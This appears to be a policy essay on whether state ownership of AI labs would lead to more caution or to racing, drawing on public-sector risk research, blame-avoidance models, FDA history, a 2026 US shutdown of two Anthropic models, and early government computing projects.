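Chang, in *Risk aversion and public sector employment*, studied decisions with much more money at stake by looking at how 6,276 South Korean employees divided their wealth between property and financial assets from 2000 to 2017. Chang counted property as the safer asset because its price had fluctuated far less than share prices. When they started their careers, public sector employees held about 68 percent of their wealth in safer assets, compared with 63 percent for private sector employees. The gap is modest, and some of it may not reflect caution, because family money also helps people buy property early and Chang could not account for it.

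Similar patterns appear in other countries. Using a long-running US survey, Dong (2017) found in *Individual Risk Preference and Sector Choice* that more risk-averse people were more likely to make a career in the public sector. Anandari and Nuryakin found the same pattern in Indonesia, using workers' answers to interview questions about hypothetical gambles.

Cautious people seem to be attracted by job security more than by the public employer. Pfeifer (2011), in *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment*, combined a large German household survey with questionnaires given to students. Cautious people tended to enter public employment, but their attitudes to career risks and unemployment mattered more than their general attitude to risk. Pfeifer also found that people who took risks earned higher wages in the private sector but not in the public sector, which gives them a reason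 to avoid the public sector.

*Risk aversion in the public sector workforce* (Lee, 2022) reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical jobs with varying features. Cautious and bold people were equally likely to choose public employment, and neither group cared about the sector once they had direct information about the job. If that is right, a state developer that could dismiss people as easily as a private lab does would attract much the same applicants, while one offering secure civil service careers would probably attract more cautious people.

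Most of these studies also provide little evidence about scientists. The public employees in the Dutch survey worked in schools, hospitals, nursing homes, welfare services and government. Teachers may account for some of the gap, because *Risk aversion and the teaching profession* (Ayaita and Stürmer, 2020) found in data on 18,381 Germans that teachers were more risk averse even than other civil servants. Public and private employees also overlap a great deal in their willingness to take risks. More than a third of the Dutch public employees took the lottery ticket, and more than half of the private employees did not. A state developer that needed a few hundred researchers could find plenty who were willing to take risks, if it wanted them and could afford them.

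### Whether the job changes people

The claim that public jobs make people cautious has much less support. Lee, Wang and Tai (2026), in *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, used a German survey that asked the same people about risk repeatedly between 2008 and 2018. They compared each person's answers across the years, so lasting differences between people could not distort the result. After accounting for total work experience, they found that public sector experience had no separate effect. Long-serving public employees might have become slightly more cautious, but further checks showed that people's attitudes to risk stayed stable.

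Lee's 2022 dissertation used the same survey and years, and partly supported the idea that long public service makes people cautious. The 2026 paper is therefore a more sceptical reading of the same data, not a new test. The Dutch and Korean studies provide independent evidence for the sceptical reading. Buurman and colleagues found no significant link between how long public employees had worked in their organisation and whether they chose the lottery ticket. Chang followed people over time and found that the gap between public and private employees' savings did not grow as they gained experience.

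Even if long public service makes people slightly more cautious, the change would be too slow to matter much for AI development. A researcher might work on several generations of models before it became noticeable.

### How organisations become cautious

Personal caution may also be a poor guide to what people do at work. In a conference paper, Weißmüller (2016) found that personal attitudes to risk carried over into professional decisions very differently among public and private employees, and that the public employees in the sample were more willing to take risks. This is a reason to look directly at organisations.

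Bozeman and Kingsley (1998), in *Risk culture in public and private organizations*, asked managers how far their colleagues and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. They called this an organisation's risk culture. It varied widely between organisations, but had little to do with whether they were public or private. Red tape, weak links between performance and promotion, and heavy involvement with elected officials were associated with more cautious cultures, while clear missions and top managers who trusted their employees were associated with bolder ones.

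This finding counts against the view that public ownership in itself makes an organisation cautious. It counts less against the argument that state ownership would make AI developers more cautious. Even if public and private organisations with equally heavy red tape behave alike, a state takeover could still make a lab more cautious by adding to its red tape.

The survey can't show that red tape causes the caution. Cautious managers may write more rules, and frustrated managers may exaggerate both the red tape and their colleagues' caution. A later survey compared US public organisations with nonprofits and found more reported caution in the public ones. The difference was largely explained by how much top managers trusted their staff and how far formal rules stopped managers from rewarding good performers and removing poor ones. These findings fit the earlier results, but they also rely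 on managers' own impressions.

*How Do Public Service Professionals Behave in Risky Situations?*, a study based on observation and interviews with staff on five public hospital wards, found similar differences inside the public sector. Staff were more likely to ask for a second opinion on a risky decision on wards where they trusted each other and discussed decisions openly. All five wards were public, so ownership can't explain the difference. The study also suggests that a trusting culture doesn't have to be reckless, since a second opinion takes a little time and may catch a mistake.

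Ritchie, of Bristol Business School, argues that government incentives favour the status quo whatever officials personally think about risk, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. Ritchie also points out that people who call governments too cautious are assuming that private companies judge risk correctly, which is one of the main points in dispute over AI. The studies can show that one group takes fewer risks than another, but not which group takes the right amount.

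### Gains, losses and falling behind

How a decision is described can matter far more than who makes it. In May 2017 researchers gave 150 public and 150 private managers in the United States a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Half the managers chose between a program that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The rest chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The expected number of survivors was 200 in every case.

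| Share choosing the gamble | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Public managers | 24% | 77% |
| Private managers | 28% | 64% |

The wording changed the share of public managers who gambled by 52 percentage points. The largest difference between the sectors was 13 points, with public managers taking more risk. That difference is uncertain, because each group had only about 75 people and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it does not support the idea that public managers are more cautious.

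The same managers also chose between contractors and between software packages, after the researchers told most of them what their organisation had chosen before. Private managers tended to stay with the earlier choice, and public managers did so less consistently, although the groups were again small.

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect of wording. In *Decision Biases and Heuristics Among Emergency Managers*, Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) gave US county emergency managers decisions from their own field. These managers too were more cautious when outcomes were described as gains than when equivalent outcomes were described as losses.

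A state developer might not stay cautious during a race. Officials who believed their country was ahead would be protecting a gain, and might accept a long review before the next training run. Officials who believed they were losing to a rival would see the same review as a way to fall further behind. Nicholson-Crotty, in *Performance and Management in the Public Sector*, found that public managers took fewer risks when their organisations were just meeting expectations, and more when performance was well below or well above them. A state developer that had fallen far behind might therefore take more risks, while one doing just well enough might be the most cautious.

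None of these experiments measured how long an organisation took to do anything, and willingness to gamble isn't the same as speed. One experiment did record how long students took to choose between lotteries. Public administration students described themselves as more cautious than business and law students and took longer to choose, but their choices did not differ significantly. Students choosing between lotteries are a poor guide to a government's pace, but the result shows how people could be slower without making safer choices.

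### What would change when a lab changed owners

A newly nationalised lab would start with the researchers it already had, none of whom had applied for a public job. The closest comparison in these studies is the 683 Koreans in Chang's data who moved from private to public employment. They showed no significant extra preference for safer assets, and they held more of their wealth in shares. But these Koreans had chosen to move, whereas the lab's researchers would get a new owner without choosing one, and those who disliked the change most could leave for a competitor.

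Even with high turnover, the staff's average willingness to take risks would change slowly. Suppose a fifth of the staff left each year, and their replacements differed from them as much as Dutch public employees differed from private ones after the adjustments. After three years, about half the staff would be new, and the share willing to take a gamble like the lottery ticket would have fallen by only about three percentage points.

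The leadership could change much faster. A government with a controlling share can replace a board in a day, and the board can replace the chief executive. If Bozeman and Kingsley are right that trust from top managers is associated with a bolder culture, a few appointments could affect the whole lab before many researchers had left. But a government that wanted faster development could appoint an impatient executive instead of a career official.

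The lab would take on the most red tape if it became a government agency. That would probably also weaken the link between performance and promotion the most, because civil service rules would limit how quickly managers could promote a brilliant newcomer or remove a poor performer. A contractor-operated laboratory could keep more of its old system.

State ownership could make the lab's mission clearer or less clear. Senator Sanders's bill would let the government's directors put several public aims ahead of profit, but it does not rank those aims. A manager who had to satisfy all of them would have good reason to wait for instructions. A government that told its developer only to overtake China would give it a very clear mission, and perhaps a bolder culture than it had under private owners.

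Contact with elected officials would be the hardest of these conditions to avoid, because any state developer that needed public money would have to ask Congress for it. Private labs already have some such contact, as OpenAI did over the release of GPT-5.6, but state ownership would increase it, most of all if the developer were a government agency.

More contact with politicians would not necessarily slow every decision. In decision tasks, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel stuck to existing policies more than other people did, and were also more likely to continue with a project because of what they had already spent on it. Politicians overseeing AI development might therefore take a long time to approve a huge training run, then refuse to stop it once they had spent money on it.

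## Why officials may prefer being late to being wrong

Even a bold official may hold back a new AI model, because a wrong approval is much easier to see than a needless delay. If an approved model helps someone attack a hospital, there will be victims, an inquiry and a signed form showing who approved it. But if a harmless model is delayed for six months, hardly anyone can say who would have benefited from it.

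### How blame reaches officials

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses, including potential ones, than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward decisions off the agenda, passing them to someone else or finding a scapegoat.

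Weaver was writing about politicians, whereas most of the people approving a state developer's releases would be appointed officials. But politicians can pass the bias on to them. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Nielsen and Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. A manager who expects this gains little from a success and can lose a lot from a failure.

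Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), describes three ways of avoiding blame: managing how events look, designing the organisation so that responsibility lies elsewhere, and following fixed routines. The second and third would probably slow a developer, because a separate safety board has to meet and staff have to complete a standard procedure. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance that anticipates trouble from the kind that reacts to it, and extra reviews before a release are the first kind. Hood thinks blame avoidance can also do some good, since it can help to establish who is responsible for what. In an AI lab, a clear record of who approved a dangerous release would be useful.

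Agencies can also be slow with one decision and quick with the next. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter argues that US agencies time new regulations strategically because the president, Congress and the courts can overturn them. Agencies often produce rules quite fast, but few people notice.

### A rule for releases

Suppose an official must either release a finished AI model or delay it. Let *p* be the chance that the release would do harm, *H* the blame the official would get for that harm, and *L* the blame for delaying a release that would have been harmless. Assume the official gets no blame for a harmless release or for delaying a harmful one.

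Releasing the model carries expected blame of *pH*, and delaying it carries (1 − *p*)*L*. An official who wants as little blame as possible releases only if *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means only if

*p* < *L* / (*H* + *L*).

The values in this table are an illustration, since nobody has measured *H* or *L* for AI.

| Situation | H | L | Official releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
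| Hardly anyone notices a delay | 100 | 1 | About 1% |
| A rival's progress makes delay embarrassing | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Falling behind is the worst failure of all | 100 | 300 | 75% |

The bureaucratic argument depends on officials staying near the first row, while the racing worry depends on them moving towards the last. The same official can do both at different times, with the same motive. When falling behind a rival becomes the failure that legislators and journalists notice, *L* rises and blame avoidance produces haste. The two views therefore share a model and disagree about how large *L* would be.

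The official's limit may be too strict or too lenient for the public. If a harmful release would do damage *D*, and delaying a harmless one would deprive the public of a benefit *B*, the best limit for the public is *B*/(*D* + *B*). The official is too cautious if *L*/*H* is smaller than *B*/*D*, and too hasty if it is larger. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, *D* could be so large that even a 1 percent limit would be far too high.

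The rule also explains why officials might order reviews that find nothing. Suppose the risk is 2 percent, *H* is 100 and *L* is 1, so the official refuses. If a completed review would reduce the blame for an accident to 40, because the official could cite it, the limit rises to 2.4 percent and the official releases the model, unchanged, after the review.

Spreading responsibility can make officials accept more risk. If ten officials sign a release and each expects a tenth of the blame for any harm, each one's *H* falls to 10. If each would still get the full blame for objecting, *L* stays at 1, and they would all accept a risk of up to 9 percent. A committee could therefore be both slower and less careful than a single official.

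Fear of blame probably affects releases more than research. A training run has no users to harm, and few outsiders know when it starts. An official who fears bad press therefore has more reason to delay a public launch than an experiment, so this motive alone might leave the speed of research largely unchanged.

A private lab can make the same two mistakes, but delay usually hurts it more than it hurts an official. Customers may choose a competitor, and staff who own shares lose money along with the investors. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was valued at $965 billion and was racing OpenAI to list its shares (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Causing harm also hurts a private lab, through lawsuits and lost trust, but a company can't lose more than it owns, while the damage to everyone else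 could be much larger. This suggests that *L*/*H* is normally higher for a private lab than for an official.

The difference isn't fixed, however. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public in April because of its hacking ability, though a wider release would presumably have earned more. A company that presents itself as careful has more to lose from an accident. Anthropic also chose an option that the rule leaves out by releasing the model to a few trusted users first. An official could do the same, which would reduce both the risk and the complaints about delay.

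### Officials who say yes to avoid complaints

The first row of the table is based on the assumption that the victims of a bad release complain more loudly than the people a delay hurts, but in some public bodies the reverse is true. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modelled an official who decides whether to give people something they want, such as a visa or a medical procedure. Superiors can't check every case, so they investigate mostly when someone complains. People complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved, so an official who fears investigation has a reason to approve too many requests.

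Prendergast found that the organisation's best response looks like bad management. It ignores some justified complaints, investigates more of the cases in which nobody complained, and lets decisions take longer than the work requires. In this model, superiors accept the delay because officials who have gathered more evidence are surer of being right, and so less afraid to refuse.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) developed a related model and tested it on the state commissions that regulate US electricity companies. A commissioner can open a review that may lower a company's prices, or do nothing. Opening a review is right only if the company's costs have fallen. Commissioners see imperfect evidence about costs, and more capable commissioners judge it better. The company knows its true costs. It publicises any mistaken review but says nothing when a commissioner should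 have opened one but didn't.

Able commissioners can accept this because they are usually right and the publicity makes them look good. Less able ones sometimes do nothing even when the evidence favours a review, because then nobody will discover their mistake. They still open some reviews. If they never did, opening one would mark a commissioner as able, and they would be tempted to do it.

The model predicts that longer terms of office lead to more reviews when costs are falling, because commissioners with years left in the job worry less about how they look to future employers. A theory based on bribery predicts fewer reviews, since long terms give companies more time to buy influence. Leaver tested both predictions using data on 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Having a six-year term rather than a five-year one raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points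 on average. The increase was about 12 points where cost conditions most favoured a review, and zero where they least favoured one.

The longer term was also associated with household electricity prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimates the saving at around $20 per household a year, but that figure is based on roughly three times as much electricity as a typical American home uses, so $7 is probably closer. The records also don't consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review. Leaver adjusted for things that make companies likely to ask, and the evidence still fits fear of criticism much better than bribery.

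These models suggest that officials avoid mistakes that someone has the knowledge and motive to expose. A private lab that thinks a regulator has wrongly blocked its model can brief journalists and go to court. A state developer's managers would find it much harder to campaign against the government that appointed them. State ownership could therefore silence the people best placed to complain about delay, which would lower *L* and strengthen the case that a state developer would be slow. Leaver's results also suggest that giving long terms to the officials who approve releases would partly remedy this.

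### The record of drug approval

Drug regulators have made this kind of decision for decades. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and never approved it. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

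Kelsey was unusual in getting credit for a delay. The FDA more often got blamed for approving drugs. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that the agency could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. In the release rule, *H* was large and *L* was close to zero.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, and that it cost patients more than it saved them. Later economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, since drug innovation also slowed in Britain. But Peltzman was right that the harm from delay is harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. Doctors can identify a patient injured by a drug, but the deaths of patients waiting for one are usually recorded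 as deaths from their disease.

AIDS made those patients visible. The FDA approved AZT, the first drug against the disease, in March 1987, less than four months after the manufacturer applied. In October 1988 activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to other treatments. In a 2002 study of several hundred drugs, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA decided faster when the disease a drug treated got more media coverage and had richer patient groups, as the rule predicts when *L* rises.

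In 1992, Congress raised *L* for nearly all new drugs by letting the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting target dates, which made a missed date a failure that anyone could count. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had cut short at most about 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of that finding.

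The FDA is no longer slow by international standards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared drug applications from 2001 to 2010 and found a median total review time of 322 days in the United States, 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. The FDA can also be too lenient. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that patient groups badly wanted, although none of its eleven outside advisers had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

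Another study suggests that the agency makes both mistakes. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjaei calculated in 2019 what chance of approving a useless drug would be best for patients, given the severity of each disease. They found that the usual standard, a 2.5 percent chance, was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for some less deadly diseases. Officials may prefer a uniform standard partly because it is easy to defend.

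Drug approval therefore supports the caution argument when few people notice delays, and the worry about racing when many do. The FDA took decades to change, and patients had to organise to bring that about. A government worried about China might raise *L* for AI much faster.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government faced a similar decision about AI in June 2026 and made it in about a day. Anthropic's Mythos models could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. From April, the company shared the first version with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic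 had told the government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

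At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company said. Soon after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point out that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

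Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without agreement. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA) said Anthropic's early changes weren't good enough, and the heads of several agencies had to approve the final ones. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Lutnick's letter called "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

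The government banned the models quickly but was slow to lift the ban. One department could issue the order with the president's backing, but many officials had to agree before it ended. Still, a source told Axios that Washington had moved faster, and involved far more agencies, than one would expect for a single technical problem.

### Competing explanations for the order

Officials described the jailbreak as a national security threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the security expert Katie Moussouris also read Amazon's report and thought the government's response went well beyond what was in it. The best reply to Anthropic is that a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. An administration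 official told Axios that other companies' models fell below the bar Mythos had set.

Distrust between the government and Anthropic had been growing for weeks. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If that report is right, Amazon's warning may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

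Politics may also have contributed. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, though other sources blamed Anthropic's poor communication with the administration (*They screwed us*, 2026).

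Blame avoidance also fits the timing, though no official gave it as a reason. Before 11 June, an attack using Fable 5 would have been mainly Anthropic's failure. After Amazon and the other companies called, it would have been an attack that senior officials had been warned about. *H* therefore rose sharply that night, even if *p* barely changed. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied", which is consistent with blame avoidance but could equally describe sincere alarm.

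*L* then rose during the shutdown. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, whereas an unreleased model has few users to disappoint. Security experts wrote an open letter to the administration, allied governments complained, and on 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory board, warned in The Free Press that the order could cripple AI progress. By 26 June a Commerce Department spokesman was promising both security and continued American leadership in AI.

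The settlement is also what an official trying to avoid blame would want. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, so officials could say they had fixed the problem they were warned about. It also flags more harmless coding requests, though, and Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But a regulator who cared only about safety might have accepted the same fix, so the outcome doesn't show which motive mattered most.

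### Regulating a lab and owning one

The state acted here as a regulator, using export law to stop Anthropic, in which it held no controlling stake. The episode is evidence that US officials will halt a private lab's model, but only indirect evidence of what they would do with a state-owned lab. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the important contest is over who decides when a model is safe to release, regardless of who owns the company.

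*H* and *L* would both be higher for a government that owned Anthropic. It would have lost revenue during the 18 days without its best models, which raises *L*, and it would have built the product that officials considered dangerous, which raises *H*. The June episode doesn't show which effect would be larger. But a government owner could have withdrawn the models with an internal instruction, and the dispute might never have become public. Without that publicity, there would have been less of the pressure that helped to end the shutdown.

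The order also made private labs more cautious. OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing before launch. A lab that releases a flawed model now risks a sudden ban as well as lawsuits and bad publicity, so its own *H* has risen.

The ban on foreign nationals also went further than a normal release delay, because it stopped some of Anthropic's researchers from using the company's best models in their work. A government that owned the lab would have had a strong reason to exempt them.

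## The record of state computing programs

Governments have built and paid for computers since the 1940s. Several of their projects had close rivals in companies, universities or other countries, which makes it easier to distinguish delays caused by caution from delays with other causes, such as a shortage of engineers.

### Colossus and Turing's ACE

The closest comparison is British, because the same government laboratory worked on two machines within three years. In 1943 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed a machine to help them read encrypted teleprinter messages between German army commanders. The Post Office, a government department that also ran Britain's telephones, built one at its research station at Dollis Hill in London. According to the popular story, the engineer Tommy Flowers built this machine, Colossus, in about eleven months despite officials' doubts that it would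 work, and paid for many of the parts himself, which would mean that Colossus succeeded in spite of the state.

*Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) gives a very different history, based on the archives. In February 1943 Winston Churchill's chief military adviser authorised the Post Office to use whatever staff and materials the work needed. When the head of Dollis Hill worried about supplies in May, Bletchley Park invoked Churchill's support, and within five days a senior Post Office official had promised the necessary authority. Max Newman, the mathematician in charge of the codebreaking machines, had called Flowers's electronic design basically the right approach as early as 1 March. He wanted a simpler machine first as insurance, and Dollis Hill agreed to work on both.

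The simpler machine, Heath Robinson, was working by June. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Colossus became the priority only around September, which would leave about four months for detailed design and construction. The engineers could work that fast because they had already developed three of its four main parts for the Robinson machines. Colossus reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and finished its first job on 5 February, though it needed frequent repairs until late March. By then it could process around fifteen messages a day, while each Robinson could process one.

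High priority didn't guarantee speed, even in wartime. The Post Office was supposed to deliver six more Robinsons by late August 1943, but the first two didn't arrive until November. In the United States, the engineer Vannevar Bush's attempts to build codebreaking machines that combined electronics with microfilm failed badly. Bush relied on graduate students, while Dollis Hill had professional engineers and access to the Post Office's factories.

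After the war, Alan Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government research centre, and designed a general-purpose computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Approval came quickly. Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* reports that Turing finished the proposal at the end of 1945 and that NPL's executive committee backed it unanimously in March 1946. But NPL had no engineers who could build it, so it turned to Flowers at Dollis Hill, the Post Office's research station. The Post Office had a large backlog of telephone work, and Flowers could spare only two people.

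Those two engineers also had trouble finding out what to build. Turing had reached the fifth version of the design by May 1946 and the seventh by the end of the year. One of them, Allen Coombs, recalled visiting NPL and finding that the previous week's idea was already out of date.

NPL then asked the government's radar laboratory at Malvern for help. *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) reports that most of the radar laboratory's best circuit engineers had moved to the atomic energy program. Malvern's leading expert on computer memory, Freddie Williams, was leaving for Manchester University. Williams turned down an NPL contract, partly because its terms were more restrictive than academics were used to. Talks with Cambridge University failed for similar reasons.

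The later delays were mostly NPL's own fault. Its director, Sir Charles Darwin, decided in March 1947 to create an electronics group, but the laboratory took until August to transfer the staff. Meanwhile, Harry Huskey, a visiting American engineer, had begun building a small version of Turing's machine. Darwin stopped that work in the autumn under the influence of the new group's head, who soon left for a private company. *Alan Turing's Electronic Nightmare* (Beaver, 2013) reports that Turing's superior then judged that the project had advanced little in eighteen months. A reduced machine, the Pilot ACE, ran its first program on 10 May 1950, after English Electric, a private manufacturer, lent NPL some engineers.

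Manchester's first computer ran a program on 21 June 1948, and Cambridge's did on 6 May 1949. NPL was about two years behind Manchester, although the Manchester machine was a tiny prototype and the Pilot ACE could do much more. Both rivals were small university teams, not private companies, and their mathematicians and engineers worked closely together. Lavington notes that the Cambridge group wanted a usable machine soon rather than the best possible one. NPL could have taken the same approach, since Huskey's small machine might well have worked in 1948.

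Caution explains some of NPL's delay. The Treasury provided £10,000 for a first machine but did not guarantee the much larger sum for the full one. Newman, by then at Manchester, had a grant that Beaver puts at £35,000. The five months spent moving staff between divisions also look like ordinary bureaucracy. But the shortage of engineers came first, and Turing's changing designs and Darwin's poor management made it worse. Copeland and Proudfoot blame the administrators more than Turing, whom they plainly admire, though they accept that the constant changes slowed the Post Office.

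Colossus was also an easier project in some ways. It had one job and a fixed target, while the ACE was meant to solve any problem and needed a new kind of memory. But Coombs's experience suggests that procedures also mattered. During the war, the Colossus engineers ordered full-scale circuits without testing a model first. When Coombs proposed doing the same in peacetime, managers refused. "War is one thing; peace is another," he concluded. This is direct evidence against the premise that governments keep their normal rules when the stakes rise.

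### Two American machines that beat a private supplier

Huskey went home and joined another government laboratory, the US National Bureau of Standards. The bureau had decided in 1948 to build a computer in Los Angeles, the SWAC, because it was tired of waiting for commercial suppliers, and Huskey led the work. The SWAC was the fastest computer in the world when the team completed it in 1950, according to the Computer History Museum's *A New Speed Record*. Huskey therefore succeeded at one government laboratory within about two years of another stopping his project.

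The bureau's other machine, the SEAC, is even better evidence that a state laboratory can be quick. In 1947 the Census Bureau, the Army and the Air Force decided to buy computers, the Univacs, from a company founded by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built the wartime ENIAC. By 1948 the Univacs were clearly going to be late, so the Bureau of Standards decided to build an interim computer, the SEAC, in its own laboratory. It was in continuous use by May 1950, a year before the company delivered its first Univac, according to *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* from NIST, as the bureau is now called. The SEAC stayed in use for 14 years.

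The bureau's engineers were already developing computer components, and several agencies were waiting for the results, so the laboratory had both the skills and a reason to hurry. It also settled for a modest design, while the private company was attempting a harder product that it could sell repeatedly. An official account from 1955, quoted by Schooley, attributes the commercial delays to technological and contractual difficulties. The government was the customer, so its own rules may have caused some of the contractual delays in buying a computer, even as its engineers were building one.

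### Copying IBM and the failure of OGAS

The Soviet Union also had talented computer designers. Sergei Lebedev's team had a small machine running in Kyiv by 1951. The team's BESM-6, in production by 1968, could perform about a million operations a second. But different ministries and institutes produced many designs that couldn't run each other's programs. IBM had solved this problem for its customers with the System/360, a family of compatible computers that it announced in 1964 and began shipping in 1965.

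In late 1967 the Soviet government ordered its own family of compatible computers, and by the end of 1969 officials had decided to copy IBM's. Lebedev and several colleagues preferred to work with the British company ICL, which was willing to cooperate. Officials who favoured copying IBM wanted to use the huge stock of programs its customers had already written. Soviet factories began producing the first model in 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries and two years after IBM announced its next generation.

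Copying IBM was a cautious choice, because an official could defend it more easily than an original Soviet design that failed. It may also have been sensible. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, who studied the program in 1978, thought it had considerably improved the computers available in the Soviet bloc. The delay had more to do with incapacity than caution. Soviet industry struggled to make reliable electronic components and disk drives, and engineers had to work out IBM's design without its help. Even with better factories, a policy of copying would have kept them behind IBM.

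Caution and incapacity explain much less about OGAS, a plan for a national computer network to run the Soviet economy. Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed in 1959 that civilian planners share the army's computers. He lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. By 1964 he had designed a system with a centre in Moscow and up to 200 regional and 20,000 local centres.

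The Politburo considered the plan in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leadership approved only a much weaker program for separate computer systems in factories and ministries. The historians Slava Gerovitch, in *InterNyet* (2008), and Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blame rivalry within the government. The statistical administration and the planning agency both wanted to control the network. Ministries also had reason to withhold their figures, because a ministry that revealed its real capacity could expect higher production targets. The ministries built their own systems, most of which couldn't exchange data.

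The officials involved fought over a decision that would have moved power from some of them to others; they weren't avoiding decisions for fear of making a mistake. The Soviet military did build computer networks for air and missile defence, where a single ministry controlled the whole system, so the country had at least some of the necessary skills.

Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years and warned that the project would be harder than the space and atomic programs combined. A finance minister could have objected on those grounds without any bureaucratic motive. Even with every ministry's support, a network that large might have failed because of the limits of 1970 telephone lines and computers.

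The US Defense Department, another state body, moved much faster with a much smaller network. Its research agency, ARPA, invited bids in the summer of 1968 for the equipment to link computers at universities and research centres. The winning company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, started work in January 1969 and installed the first machine in Los Angeles around the start of September. By the end of the year the network, called the ARPANET, connected four sites. It later grew into the internet. ARPA was paying for most of the computers it wanted to connect, so it could overcome some researchers' reluctance to share theirs.

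### The Plan Calcul, Bull and Minitel

President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a French computer program, in 1966 in response to two setbacks. In 1964 the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, which was close to bankruptcy. Around the same time, the US government had blocked the sale of a powerful American computer to the French nuclear weapons program. The plan merged several smaller firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

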